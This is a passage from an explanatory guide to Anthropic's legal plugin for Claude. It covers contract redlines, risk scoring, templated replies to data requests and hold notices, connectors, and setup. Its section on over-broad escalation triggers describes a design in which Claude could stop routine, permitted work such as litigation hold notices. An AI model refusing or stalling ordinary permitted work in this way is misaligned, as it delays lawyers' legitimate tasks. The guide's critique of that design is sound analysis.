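| 18 months' fees | $180,000 | Green | None |

A liability cap of three months' fees is red because it is below the acceptable range of 6 to 24 months. That rating can be disputed, since the sample's triggers for liability don't include a low cap, and someone might argue that three months is still "negotiable" and therefore yellow. Panaversity's *Contract Review and Redlines* (2026) rates a three-month cap yellow and calls it a nice-to-have, even though its explanation says the cap is below the acceptable range. That rating contradicts Anthropic's definition of red. Panaversity's other lesson has a simple fix, adding "cap below 6 months' fees" to the list of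 triggers.

A cap of 30 months is better than the standard for this customer, which makes it green, but it is also above the range, which makes it red. Green makes more sense if the customer is unlikely to owe the vendor much. A customer could write "at least 6 months" in its playbook instead of a range with an upper limit.

In Anthropic's format, the redline for the three-month cap might look like this (the contract wording is invented):

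> Clause: Section 11.2, Limitation of Liability
>
> Current language: "Each party's total liability will not exceed the fees paid by Customer in the three (3) months before the claim arose."
>
> Proposed redline: "Each party's total liability will not exceed the fees paid **or payable** by Customer in the ~~three (3)~~ **twelve (12)** months before the claim arose."
>
> Rationale: A cap of one year's fees is common for subscription software and treats both parties equally.
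>
> Priority: Must-have
>
> Fallback: Six months' fees, currently $60,000. Anything lower goes to senior counsel.

Because the clause is red, Claude would also explain the danger to the customer, estimate the exposure (here, $110,000 of the $140,000 loss) and name an approver. Anthropic's format calls for text a lawyer can copy, while the company's later Word add-in can make tracked changes in the contract itself.

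The vendor is meant to read the rationale, but not the priority or fallback. If someone forwards the whole report, the vendor will learn that the customer would settle for six months.

Market data support the request for twelve months. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) finds that 96% of the software subscription agreements it studied cap liability at one times fees, and only 2.5% at half that. All these agreements start from Common Paper's standard contract, so the figures partly reflect its template. Still, the parties could change the cap, and few accepted a lower one. The six-month fallback would therefore be a rather poor result for the customer by these figures.

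Common Paper's *understanding the limitation of liability clause* explains that the words "or payable" stop the cap from shrinking just because the customer hasn't yet paid an invoice. But they don't help with a claim early in the contract. If the tax error happens after two months, when the customer has been billed only $20,000, a cap based on the previous twelve months' fees could also be $20,000. Panaversity's sample redline avoids this by setting the cap at the greater of twelve months' fees and a fixed sum, which could be $120,000 here.

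*Vendor Agreement Review* goes further, telling Claude that "the cap amount is the least important part of the cap". Claude must also report whether the cap covers indirect losses, which fees it counts, and which claims are exempt from it. For a payroll customer, a six-month general cap with a much higher limit for data breaches could be better than a twelve-month cap on everything. The February sample doesn't include a position on such higher limits, but a company can add one.

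### Setting priorities for the negotiation

Claude ranks its redlines in three tiers.

| Priority | Anthropic's examples | In the payroll contract |
|---|---|---|
| Must-have | Uncapped or seriously inadequate liability terms; missing protection for regulated data; threats to core intellectual property; conflicts with regulation | The three-month cap; a missing DPA |
| Should-have | A better cap within the acceptable range; fairer indemnities; easier termination; audit rights | Raising a six-month cap to twelve; a right to leave on 30 days' notice |
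| Nice-to-have | Preferred governing law when the alternative is acceptable; notice periods; small changes to definitions; insurance certificates | New York law instead of Delaware law |

Anthropic's strategy is to start with the must-haves and trade nice-to-haves for should-haves. For example, the payroll customer might accept Delaware law if the vendor lets it leave on 30 days' notice. The customer shouldn't give up a must-have without approval from someone more senior. Claude should also keep its requests reasonable and adjust their tone to the relationship, because aggressive redlines slow negotiations.

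The report's analysis ends with a summary for the business, covering the overall risk, the three most important issues, a negotiation plan and any time pressure. If the customer's old payroll contract runs out in a week, Claude might recommend fixing only the cap and the DPA. The ranking depends on what Claude knows about the deal, so a user who skips the opening questions will get a less useful plan.

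In the last step, Claude suggests an approval route, but only if the company has connected its contract lifecycle management (CLM) software, which stores contracts and tracks their approval. None of the original plugin's five preconfigured connectors is for a CLM system, so many users would never see this step.

### The separate risk score

A red clause is far from what the company wanted, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. An odd choice of governing law in a $500 subscription might be red but hardly matter. The plugin has a separate method for estimating danger, described in Anthropic's *Legal Risk Assessment Skill*, which also works for matters other than contracts, such as a threatened lawsuit.

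Claude rates severity (how bad the result would be) and likelihood from 1 to 5, then multiplies them.

| Rating | Severity | Financial loss as a share of the relevant value | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | None that matters | Remote |
| 2 | Low | Under 1% | Unlikely |
| 3 | Moderate | 1–5% | Possible |
| 4 | High | 5–25% | Likely |
| 5 | Critical | Over 25% | Almost certain |

Severity also takes account of disruption, publicity and regulatory trouble. The score determines the colour, and this scale has four colours instead of three.

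| Score | Colour | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Green | Accept the risk, record it, and review it quarterly or yearly |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Reduce the risk, give it an owner, and review it about monthly |
| 10–15 | Orange | Brief senior counsel, plan a response, and review it weekly |
| 16–25 | Red | Brief the general counsel and executives at once, hire outside counsel, and review it daily |

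If the relevant value of the payroll contract is one year's fees, $120,000, the tax error would leave the customer with a $110,000 loss under the three-month cap. That is about 92% of the contract's value, so the severity is 5. If the error is unlikely, the likelihood is 2 and the score is 5 × 2 = 10, which is orange. With the twelve-month cap, the remaining loss is $20,000, or about 17%, so the severity falls to 4 and the score to 8, which is yellow.

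The six-month fallback leaves a loss of $80,000, or about 67% of one year's fees, so it still scores 10. The contract review would rate that cap yellow and let the lawyer accept it, while the risk assessment would send it to senior counsel. Anthropic doesn't say which result should prevail. It also doesn't define "relevant value". The same loss is about 22% of three years' fees ($360,000), which would lower the score to 8.

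The percentages can also overstate the risk in small contracts. On a $120,000 contract, any loss over $30,000 counts as critical on the financial test, even if it would matter little to a large company. Anthropic tells companies to adapt the scales to their own appetite for risk, and adding fixed dollar amounts would be a good first change.

Multiplying the ratings also gives odd results at the extremes. A remote disaster and a trivial but almost certain problem both score 5. A disaster that is merely possible scores 15 and stays orange, because red requires both ratings to be at least 4.

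Any active lawsuit, government investigation or possible criminal liability needs outside counsel whatever its score, as do matters that affect securities disclosures or require the board's attention. For a formal assessment, Claude writes a memo that gives reasons for both ratings, compares ways to reduce the risk, and estimates what risk would remain. Lawyers should check the likelihood rating especially carefully. In the payroll example, changing it from unlikely to possible raises the twelve-month cap's score from 8 to 12 and changes the recommendation from monitoring the risk to briefing senior counsel.

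## How does it draft routine replies and other correspondence?

With `/respond`, which Anthropic later renamed `/legal-response`, Claude drafts replies to recurring requests, such as a customer asking for a copy of her data or a vendor asking for an insurance certificate. Claude fills in a template that the legal team has already approved, and it is supposed to stop when a request is too unusual or risky for a template.

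### From inquiry to draft

The user names the type of inquiry. For example, `/legal-response hold` is for a litigation hold, a notice that staff must preserve documents relevant to a legal dispute. If the user leaves out the type, Claude lists the available types. It then looks for a matching template in `legal.local.md` or a separate templates folder. If it finds none, it tells the user, offers to help write one, and provides a default structure in the meantime.

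Before drafting anything, Claude checks for escalation triggers. As in the contract playbook, these are circumstances in which a more senior or specialist lawyer has to take over. Claude then asks for the details the template needs. For a hold notice, these include the name of the dispute, the people who must preserve documents, and the dates and systems it covers.

Anthropic's *legal-response*, the later version of the instructions, requires every reply to have the correct names, facts, deadline and signature block. Claude should use less legal language with business colleagues and adjust the tone for an adversary or an urgent matter. It should check that the law it cites applies where the requester lives. The user then sees the draft, followed by a note about triggers and a list of follow-up actions.

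The quality of the reply depends mostly on the template. The February version of Anthropic's *Canned Responses Skill* recommends that each template state when to use it, when not to use it, and when the team last checked it. If a lawyer keeps correcting the same sentence in the drafts, Claude should suggest changing the template.

### The categories and their triggers

The instructions cover seven kinds of correspondence, and a company can add its own.

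| Category | Typical replies | Triggers specific to the category |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject requests | Acknowledging a request, checking identity, supplying or deleting data, refusing, extending the deadline | A child's data; a current or former employee in a dispute; data under a litigation hold; health, biometric or genetic data; an unusually broad request; a place with unusual rules; a request from a regulator |
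| Litigation holds | First notice, reminder, change of scope, release | Possible criminal liability; unclear or disputed scope; earlier holds on a related matter; conflict with a duty to delete data; serious disruption to the business; an objection from someone who received the notice |
| Privacy questions | Answers about cookies, data sharing, children's data or transfers abroad | – |
| Vendor questions | Answers about contract status, amendments, audits or certificates | A dispute or possible breach; a threat to sue or terminate; a regulatory question; a binding commitment; an effect on current negotiations |
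| NDA requests | Sending the company's form, accepting the other side's with changes, declining, renewing | A competitor; classified government information; a possible merger or acquisition; an unusual subject, such as AI training data |
| Subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) | Acknowledging, objecting, asking for more time, sending documents with a cover letter | Always needs a lawyer |
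| Insurance notices | Reporting a claim, adding information, answering an insurer that reserves the right not to pay | – |

The NDA triggers are a later addition. In February, Claude had only the general triggers for that category, which apply to all correspondence. It should stop if a matter:

- involves potential litigation or a regulatory investigation
- comes from a regulator, government agency or law enforcement
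- could create a binding commitment or give up a legal right
- could lead to criminal liability
- has attracted media attention or probably will
- is unlike anything the team has handled before
- falls under several countries' laws that conflict
- involves senior executives or board members

When Claude finds a trigger, it stops work on the templated reply, alerts the user, explains which trigger it found and why it matters, and recommends someone to take over. It then offers a draft marked "DRAFT - FOR COUNSEL REVIEW ONLY".

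The user can still get a letter, and anyone can delete the label and send it. The stop mainly helps users who want to do the right thing but haven't noticed the problem.

### A customer asks for her data

Suppose Marta Claes, a customer in Belgium, emails Northfield Foods on Monday 2 February 2026 and asks for a copy of her personal data. The company has no reason to doubt her identity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her a right to the data. A privacy officer types `/legal-response dsr` (for "data subject request"), Claude finds no triggers, and the officer supplies the details. The result might look like this:

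> To: Marta Claes
>
> Subject: Your Data Access Request (Reference NF-014)
>
> Dear Ms Claes,
>
> Thank you for your email of 2 February 2026 requesting a copy of your personal data under the GDPR. We are collecting the data we hold about you.
>
> You will receive our full response by 2 March 2026. If you have questions, please contact our privacy team. You also have the right to complain to the Belgian Data Protection Authority.
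>
> Escalation check: No triggers detected.
>
> Follow-up actions: (1) Log the request. (2) Search the order, payment and email systems. (3) Set a reminder for 23 February.

The date in the second paragraph is the part to check. EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a summary from the board of EU data protection regulators, gives the time limit for replying as one month. Claeys & Engels, a Belgian law firm, explains that a request arriving on 5 March needs an answer by 5 April, or by the next working day if 5 April is a weekend or holiday. Ms Claes's deadline is therefore Monday 2 March.

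But Anthropic's *Compliance Skill* lists the GDPR deadline as 30 days. For a request received on 2 February, that gives 4 March, two days after the calendar-month deadline. The error matters only for requests that arrive in February or at the very end of January, because 30 days is otherwise no longer than a calendar month. Claude may still use the correct rule, because Anthropic also tells it to match deadlines to the applicable law, but relying on that is risky when the plugin's table has the wrong number.

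According to Claeys & Engels, if the company needs to verify who the requester is, the one-month period starts only once it has done so. The company can also take two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must tell the requester why. For Ms Claes, an extension would run to Monday 4 May, because 2 May is a Saturday. If a Californian customer had written on the same day, the company would have to acknowledge the request within 10 business days and answer it within 45 days, by 19 March.

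The email above is also the easy part. Somebody still has to find the data in every system, remove anything that would harm other people's rights, and work out whether an exemption applies. The compliance skill has a checklist for this, but `/legal-response` has no step in which Claude collects the data itself. (The practice-area plugins that Anthropic released in May include a dedicated "DSAR Responder", according to AI Playbooks' *Claude for Legal* (2026). DSAR stands for data subject access request.)

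### The same request from a former employee

Now suppose that Ms Claes used to work for Northfield and is disputing her dismissal. Her email is the same, but this time Claude should produce something like this:

> Claude did not generate a templated response because this request triggered an escalation. The requester is a former employee with an active dispute, and the matter also involves potential litigation. Her data may include emails and appraisals that bear on the dismissal, and leaving something out could become an issue in the case. Claude recommends sending the request to employment counsel today. The deadline is 2 March 2026. Claude can prepare an acknowledgment marked "DRAFT - FOR COUNSEL REVIEW ONLY".

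Stopping here is right because the law gets harder. ComplexDiscovery's *Sufficient, Transparent, and Accessible?* reproduces an example from the EU guidelines in which someone is suing over an unfair dismissal, and national rules on what the two sides of a lawsuit must show each other can limit what the person receives. But the company can't simply refuse because of the dispute. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 19 March 2026 that a company may reject even a first request as abusive, but Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* notes that the company has a high burden of proof and must show abusive intent.

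The stop doesn't pause the one-month period. If the file sits in a lawyer's inbox until 3 March, Northfield will have missed the deadline.

The order of the steps is also flawed. Claude checks for triggers before it asks for details, and it then asks for the requester's name and contact information, the type of request, the data involved, the applicable law and the deadline. None of these would reveal that Ms Claes is a former employee, let alone one in a dispute. Claude also isn't instructed to search the company's systems for her name, so the privacy officer has to know about the dispute and mention it. In a large company, the privacy team may well not know. Claude would then treat her as an ordinary customer and report that it had detected no triggers.

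The February triggers included anyone in active litigation or a dispute with the company, while the later version mentions only current and former employees. A customer suing the company would still trigger a stop, but only under the general rule about potential litigation.

### Triggers that stop too much

Read literally, that general rule would stop Claude from ever producing a routine litigation hold notice. Companies send these notices because they are in a lawsuit or expect one, so every notice involves potential litigation. Yet hold notices are a listed use, and Anthropic provides a sample template for them.

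Anthropic can't have meant every hold notice to fail the general test, because the hold category's own, narrower triggers, such as a disputed scope, would then be pointless. Claude will probably recognise this most of the time and write the notice. But the general test explicitly covers all categories, with no stated exception, so Claude could also reasonably interpret it as an instruction to stop. The result may therefore vary, as with the NDA colours.

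Several other general triggers are too broad in the same way:

- Accepting the other side's NDA creates a binding commitment, and it is one of the listed replies to an NDA request.
- Many insurance notices report a claim that somebody has made against the company, which again involves potential litigation.
- Any category counts as unprecedented the first time a team uses it.

After an unnecessary stop, the user can still ask for the marked draft and a lawyer can approve it. The delay could matter for a hold notice, though, because staff may go on deleting emails until the notice arrives. The more serious risk is that people who see a warning on every notice will stop reading the warnings, and may click past one about something important, such as a conflict with a legal duty to delete data.

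A company can fix most of this in its settings file or its templates. For example:

- Hold notices: ignore the general trigger for potential litigation and use the hold-specific triggers.
- Data requests: before checking triggers, ask whether the requester has worked for the company, has a dispute with it, or has data under a litigation hold.
- EU data requests: the deadline is one calendar month from receipt, not 30 days.
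- Acknowledgments of data requests: prepare these even if a trigger applies, but say nothing about what the company will disclose.

The last rule is a matter of judgement, and some employment lawyers would rather see every word that goes to an opponent. The rule would help in California, where a stop could otherwise use up the 10 business days allowed for the acknowledgment.

### Getting the reply into an email

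Anthropic tells Claude to show the user every reply before suggesting that anyone send it. If the company has connected its email, Claude can also offer to create a draft in the mailbox.

At first this offer was of little use to most teams. The plugin came with only one email connector, for Microsoft 365, which could read messages but not write them, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) confirmed in April. Lawyers who used Outlook had to copy the text across by hand. The connector couldn't add deadlines to the calendar either, although Anthropic's instructions have Claude offer to set reminders.

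That changed on 7 July 2026, when Anthropic added what it calls write tools (*Release notes*, 2026). Claude can now draft and send Outlook messages if the company's administrators allow it. Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365* adds that Claude can't include attachments. It can write the email that accompanies the company's standard NDA or the copy of Ms Claes's data, but someone has to attach the file. Messages that Claude sends carry a header identifying them as "agent-initiated", which the recipient's IT staff could find.

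Later versions of the plugin also include a Gmail connector, which lets Claude draft, send, reply to and forward messages. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that by default Claude asks for approval before sending, but in Auto mode it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the message as risky or the company requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* describes a flood of comments from ordinary Gmail users who also worried about this after Anthropic announced the feature.

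For legal correspondence, a team should keep the approval step on. The plugin's instruction to show the draft first is only text, while the connector's approval setting is an actual control. (Anthropic's later Outlook add-in leaves replies as drafts until the user clicks send.)

### Where the facts come from

Several of the plugin's functions gather the information that replies need, and most of them depend heavily on connected systems. A company has to connect its own CLM software and its customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks customers and sales.

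| Function | Systems Claude searches | Result without them |
|---|---|---|
| Daily briefing | Email, calendar, chat, CLM, CRM | The usual headings, mostly empty, and a list of unavailable sources |
| Topic briefing | Documents, email, chat, CLM | Little beyond what the user supplies, with the gaps noted |
| Incident briefing | Email, chat, documents, calendar, CLM | A summary of the user's own description, general legal deadlines and a list of unknowns |
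| Meeting preparation | Calendar, email, chat, documents, CLM, CRM | An outline based on the user's answers, with a list of preparation gaps |
| Vendor check | CLM, CRM, email, documents, chat | A statement that Claude found nothing, and suggestions for searching by hand |
| Compliance check | None required | A full report, based on the user's description and Claude's general knowledge |

#### Briefings

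Anthropic's *brief* sets out three kinds of briefing. The daily one covers new requests, contracts awaiting review, the day's meetings, and deadlines. Ms Claes's email should appear in the next morning's briefing. Since 25 February 2026, Cowork has been able to run tasks on a schedule, so the briefing can be ready before the lawyer starts work.

The daily briefing lists only contracts that expire within the next 30 days, which is often too late to give notice. For example, if the payroll contract ends on 31 December and renews automatically unless Northfield gives 60 days' notice, Northfield would have to give notice by 1 November. The briefing would not list the contract until 1 December. A team can avoid this by putting notice dates in the calendar or by telling Claude to look 120 days ahead.

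Claude is also supposed to learn what each user wants in the daily briefing. An instruction file alone can't store what Claude learns, and Anthropic didn't extend Claude's memory feature to Cowork until August 2026, when it was off by default for business plans. Writing the preferences into the settings file is more dependable.

A topic briefing uses the company's records to answer a question, such as whether the company has ever let a vendor take 96 hours to report a data breach. Claude summarises earlier decisions and memos and lists what is missing. The briefing doesn't replace legal research, and Anthropic tells Claude to recommend a service such as Westlaw or Lexis when the answer depends on current law.

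The incident briefing is for emergencies, and Claude should favour speed over completeness. Suppose Tallow Payroll tells Northfield at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday that someone has stolen its payroll records. Claude would put the messages so far into a timeline, find the payroll contract and any insurance policy, and flag the GDPR's 72-hour limit for notifying regulators, which would run out at 9 a.m. on Friday. It should also point out any duty to preserve documents. Northfield would then need a hold notice, an insurance notice and a letter to Tallow. All three have templates, but Claude should not treat any of them as routine, because regulators might investigate.

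#### Meeting preparation

Before a meeting, Claude looks up who is attending, their meetings with the user over the past three months, recent correspondence and relevant contracts. Anthropic's *Meeting Briefing Skill* turns this into a briefing with open issues, talking points, decisions to make and, for a negotiation, the points the company won't concede. The content varies with the type of meeting. For a meeting with a regulator, for example, Claude adds a section on what the company can discuss without giving up legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential.

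After a meeting, Claude can turn the user's notes into a list of tasks, each with one owner and a date. Anthropic advises sending the list to "all participants". That works for an internal meeting, but the participants in a vendor call include the vendor. If one of the tasks is to ask the finance director whether Northfield could accept a lower liability cap, the lawyer should remove it before the list goes to the vendor.

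#### Vendor checks

When a colleague asks whether the company already has an NDA with Tallow, a lawyer can type `/vendor-check Tallow Payroll`. Anthropic's *vendor-check* has Claude search under different names, including the names of parent companies and subsidiaries. For each agreement, Claude reports the status, dates, renewal terms and main conditions, and it highlights any that expire within 90 days.

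Claude then looks for gaps. If Northfield has signed Tallow's main contract but Claude can't find a data processing agreement, it should flag this. It also flags expired agreements that may still impose duties, such as an NDA in its survival period.

An agreement marked "not found" may still exist. Claude searches only the last six months of email, so it could miss an NDA that someone signed a year ago and never filed. In Outlook, it also can't search the separate Online Archive, where some companies automatically move old messages. The report begins with a list of the sources Claude searched and those it couldn't reach, which is worth checking before reading the results. If Claude didn't search the CLM system, "not found" is very weak evidence that there is no agreement.

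#### Compliance checks

The compliance check works differently because it starts with a plan, such as adding fingerprint login to an app. In February, Claude could check such plans only through its general compliance skill, but the later version gives product lawyers a command for it, `/compliance-check`.

To use Anthropic's *compliance-check*, the user describes a plan, preferably including the countries and personal data involved. Claude recommends proceeding, proceeding with conditions, or getting further review. It supports the recommendation with tables of the laws that apply, what they require, the main risks and the people who need to approve the plan.

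The reference material behind the report covers only privacy. It deals with EU and Californian law in some detail and has one line each on seven other privacy laws. Anthropic's example questions include ones about a referral programme with cash rewards and customer testimonials in advertisements. Those raise issues of consumer protection and advertising law, which the material doesn't cover. Claude has to answer them from its general knowledge, but the report looks equally thorough whatever the subject.

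Even on privacy, the advice doesn't always match the rest of the plugin. The sample playbook gives vendors 72 hours to report a data breach, but the compliance instructions recommend 24 to 48, to help the company meet its own 72-hour deadline. A company that handles European data should probably put the shorter period in its playbook. Otherwise, Claude will mark a 72-hour clause green in a contract review but flag it when checking a data processing agreement.

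## How does a legal team get it and set it up?

The plugin is free, but using it in Cowork requires a paid Claude plan. Installing it takes a few clicks, but setting it up well takes longer because the legal team has to write down its negotiating positions and connect Claude to the systems that hold its contracts and email.

### How Anthropic delivered it in February 2026

Anthropic released plugins as a research preview, so customers could use them while the company was still developing the feature. According to *Personalizzare Cowork con i plugin*, the Italian version of Anthropic's launch announcement, they are available to all paid users. Most people would install the legal plugin from inside Cowork, and developers could also get the files from GitHub. For Claude Code, the README gives a one-line command: `claude plugins add knowledge-work-plugins/legal`.

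At first, Cowork ran only on Macs. Anthropic had opened it to Pro subscribers on 16 January and to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, but didn't release the Windows version until 10 February. Lawyers with Windows computers had to wait eleven days after the plugin's release, unless they used Claude Code.

The software vendor UseJunior notes that the plugin is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. A company can use, change and redistribute the files, even commercially, as long as it keeps the copyright notices and marks the files it has changed.

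In February, Cowork saved plugins on each user's machine, and Anthropic was still working on a way to distribute them across a company. Each lawyer on a team therefore had to install a separate copy. If one lawyer rewrote the NDA instructions, the others would keep using the old ones.

### Writing the playbook file

The company's positions go in the `legal.local.md` settings file. In Cowork, the file can be in any folder that the user has shared with Claude. In Claude Code, it belongs in the project's `.claude/` folder. The README's warning to companies outside the United States mentions only the `.claude/` location, which is slightly confusing. Macs normally hide folders whose names begin with a full stop, so Cowork users are better off with an ordinary folder. If the whole team has access to that folder, everyone can work from the same playbook.

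The easiest way to start is to copy the sample from the README and change it. The sample has headings for contract positions, NDA criteria and reply templates, but nothing on insurance. Northfield could add an entry like this for its payroll vendors:

```
### Insurance
- Standard position: Vendor carries $5 million of cyber insurance
- Acceptable range: $2 million or more
- Escalation trigger: No cyber insurance, or vendor refuses
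  to provide a certificate
```

The hash marks make the first line a heading, and the rest is ordinary English. The file has to be plain text, so a company whose playbook is a Word document needs to convert it. A lawyer can put the Word document in the shared folder, ask Claude to write the new file from it, and then check the numbers.

A team can also change the plugin's own instructions, for example to add an eleventh item to the NDA checklist. In Cowork, a "Customize" button starts a conversation in which Claude makes the changes. A later update may replace the edited files, although Anthropic says Cowork gives a warning first. Updates don't affect the playbook, because it is outside the plugin, so it is the better place for anything that fits there.

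### Connecting other programs

After installing the plugin, the user must sign in to Slack, Box, Egnyte, Jira and Microsoft 365 individually before Claude can access them, even though Anthropic preconfigured those connectors. Anthropic says that on Team and Enterprise plans, an owner (someone who administers the company's Claude account) must first add each connector for the whole organisation. A lawyer who has done the rest of the setup alone may therefore have to wait for the IT department.

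The company's document store is probably the best system to connect first. Anthropic suggests using Box or Egnyte for playbooks, templates and earlier contracts, which `/vendor-check` also needs. Companies that keep contracts in SharePoint can use the Microsoft 365 connector. The team can connect Slack and Jira later, unless colleagues usually send legal requests through them.

A company may also want to connect its own system, such as a contract database. Claude reaches outside services through Anthropic's cloud, even when Cowork runs on the lawyer's computer. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude* says that a custom connector must point to a server that Anthropic can reach over the public internet. If the database is behind the company's firewall, IT will have to arrange access.

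Without connectors, Claude can still review an uploaded contract, sort an NDA, answer a compliance question and fill in a reply template. It can also read folders the user has shared, so a small team could put its signed contracts in one and ask Claude to search them. The search would miss an agreement that exists only in somebody's email, but it may be enough for a company with a few dozen vendors.

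### Testing it on past contracts

A legal team can test its contract playbook the same way as its NDA criteria, on documents its lawyers have already handled. For each contract, it needs the other side's first draft and the company's marked-up reply. Claude reviews the first draft, and a lawyer compares the results with the changes the company asked for.

The marked-up replies should stay out of the shared folders during the test. Claude can read everything in those folders, and if it finds the lawyers' changes, the results will look much better than they should. If the company has connected its document store, somebody should check the list of sources Claude used.

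When Claude's redlines differ from the lawyers', Claude may have misread the contract, or the playbook may be wrong. The lawyers may also have conceded a point they would normally contest, perhaps because the deal was urgent. It is worth working out which before changing the file.

In its May deployment guide, Anthropic recommends two measurements for a pilot on live work: how long a task takes before and after the team starts using Claude, and how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without substantially rewriting it. A reviewer who approves drafts too quickly will improve both figures, so a second lawyer could reread a few of the accepted drafts to check for this. Anthropic also advises against starting with novel or high-stakes matters unless a person reviews the work closely.

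### How much technical skill it takes

Anthropic presented the plugins as easy to adapt. Axios reported that teams could customise plugins in plain language without coding. Unfiltered Bits largely agreed, but added that knowing how to code helps.

Kozaris and colleagues tested the plugin at Allens and found it well executed for an early product. But they thought corporate legal teams might struggle to get much value from it in the short term because it required technical expertise, especially if they had no legal operations staff or engineers. They didn't change their view when a Windows version was released. LegalOn, which sells competing software, also objects that customers of general AI tools have to integrate and govern the infrastructure themselves.

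These accounts are compatible. The basic setup requires no code, and a lawyer who can edit a text file can write a playbook. But connecting company systems may require an administrator, and keeping several people on the same version took some organisation in February. A large company would already have people to do this, but a company with one lawyer might not.

The playbook also requires a lot of legal work. Many companies have never agreed on positions for every clause, and two of their lawyers may disagree on the lowest acceptable liability cap. Mark Pike was referring to this work when he advised in Artificial Lawyer against using the plugin "out of the box".

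There is good evidence that setup remained a problem even after Anthropic replaced the handwritten playbook with an interview in its newer plugins. Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) reports that since May, legal teams' most common requests have been for simpler setup and easier ways to work with colleagues. Anthropic has no reason to exaggerate the demand for simpler setup.

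### The expanded version

By May 2026, the plugin had reached version 1.2.0. Its nine skills cover everything the February version did and add one new function, `/signature-request`.

To prepare a contract for signature, Claude checks the company names, attachments and signature blocks, sets the order in which people sign, and sends the document through an electronic signature service. For example, if Northfield has finished negotiating with Tallow Payroll but the final draft names Tallow's parent company as the vendor, Claude should catch the mistake before anyone signs. The plugin can now send contracts out, which the February version couldn't do, so the person using it should be sure that the contract has the necessary approval.

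Anthropic also added connectors. The expanded plugin comes preconfigured for tools including DocuSign, Gmail, Google Calendar, Notion and several task trackers. It still has no preconfigured connector for CLM software, but Anthropic lists Ironclad and Agiloft as options a company can add.

Claude now saves plugins to the user's account instead of one computer, so they are also available in ordinary chat and in Claude Code. An owner on a Team or Enterprise plan can install a plugin for everyone and make it compulsory. A team can upload its own edited copy of the plugin and publish it within the company. If the company requires review, everyone stays on the approved version until somebody approves the next one. A legal team could use this to make sure a senior lawyer sees every change to the NDA rules.

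### The practice-area plugins

On 12 May 2026, Anthropic released twelve more specialised legal plugins and more than 20 connectors to legal software. *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), on Anthropic's Italian website, describes them. Nine of the plugins are for areas of practice: commercial contracts, corporate deals, employment, privacy, product launches, regulation, AI governance, intellectual property and litigation. One is for law students, one is for legal clinics, and one finds and checks skills written by other people.

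Each plugin begins with a setup interview. For commercial contracts, Claude asks about the company's negotiating positions, who approves exceptions, and which kinds of work the lawyers most dislike. It also asks for five to ten recently signed agreements. Lawve AI's *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, a copy of Anthropic's documentation, says 20 would show a clearer pattern. Claude uses the answers and agreements to write a practice profile, a plain-English file that serves the same purpose as `legal.local.md`. The lawyer can edit it directly, and updates don't erase it.

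The interview takes 10 to 20 minutes for each plugin, according to the general README reproduced by AI Playbooks. People who want to start immediately can use a two-minute version. Anthropic says skipping the setup is the most common reason for generic results.

An interview is easier than starting with an empty file, but Claude can draw the wrong conclusions from the signed agreements. They show what the company accepted, which may be worse than what it wanted. If Northfield signed several contracts with six-month liability caps to meet tight deadlines, Claude could conclude that six months is its normal position. A lawyer should compare the finished profile with any existing playbook, especially the numbers.

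If the company both buys and sells, Claude builds the sales playbook first. The lawyer then has to run the interview again for purchasing, with `/commercial-legal:cold-start-interview --side purchasing`.

Claude saves the commercial profile at `~/.claude/plugins/config/claude-for-legal/commercial-legal/CLAUDE.md`. The `~` stands for the user's home folder, so the profile belongs to one person on one computer. If two lawyers do the interview separately, they may get different profiles and then different reviews of the same contract. It would be safer for one lawyer to do the interview, have the rest of the team check the profile, and give everyone a copy.

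Unlike the February plugin, the new commercial plugin also keeps a register of renewal dates and lists every cancellation deadline that falls within the next 90 days. In the earlier payroll example, the register would start showing the 1 November notice deadline on 3 August, while the daily briefing wouldn't list the contract until December. The register includes only contracts that Claude has reviewed through the plugin or loaded from a CLM system, so the team has to add its older contracts first.

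Claude also proposes an update to the playbook if the company has departed from its position on a clause at least five times in twelve months. A lawyer can approve or reject the update. Repeated exceptions might mean that the position is unrealistic, but they might also mean that the sales team keeps pressing the lawyers to give way, in which case the company may want to leave the playbook unchanged.

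Many of the new connectors require a separate subscription to the product they connect to, such as Ironclad, DocuSign or iManage, a document management system for lawyers. Anthropic recommends connecting a legal research service first, so that Claude can check its citations. That makes sense for research or litigation, but a team that mainly compares contracts with its own playbook should probably start with the system that stores its contracts.

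### Word, Outlook and hosted agents

Kozaris and colleagues also complained that the February plugin didn't work inside the programs lawyers already use. Anthropic's add-ins for Microsoft 365 now put Claude in a sidebar in Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint. They are available on every paid Claude plan, and users or their company's IT staff can install them from Microsoft's app store. Typing `/` in the sidebar brings up the skills from the user's plugins.

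In Word, a lawyer can accept or reject each of Claude's tracked changes, as with a colleague's edits. Claude can also remove internal comments before the contract goes to the other side, which would help keep a vendor from seeing Northfield's fallback position. In Outlook, Claude picks out incoming contract requests and drafts replies.

The add-ins are separate from the Microsoft 365 connector. An add-in lets the user work with Claude inside Word or Outlook, while the connector lets Claude search the company's email and files when the user works in Cowork. Many teams will want both.

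Companies with engineers can also run the practice-area skills as hosted agents through Claude Managed Agents, which runs Claude on Anthropic's servers without a lawyer starting each task. Anthropic's example is an agent that sorts thousands of incoming NDAs, but none of the five templates that come with a deployment script is for this. They are for monitoring regulations, renewals, court dockets and product launches, and for reviewing documents in company acquisitions. A company that wanted an automatic NDA sorter would have to build it from the commercial plugin's skills and connect it to wherever its NDAs arrive. Few small legal teams would have enough NDAs to justify such a software project.

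### The legal artifacts

On 28 October 2026, Anthropic responded to the requests for simpler setup with six ready-made legal artifacts. An artifact is an interactive tool, such as a table or tracker, that opens inside Claude and that a team can share with colleagues. Each legal artifact opens with a filled-in example, so users can see the result before they add anything.

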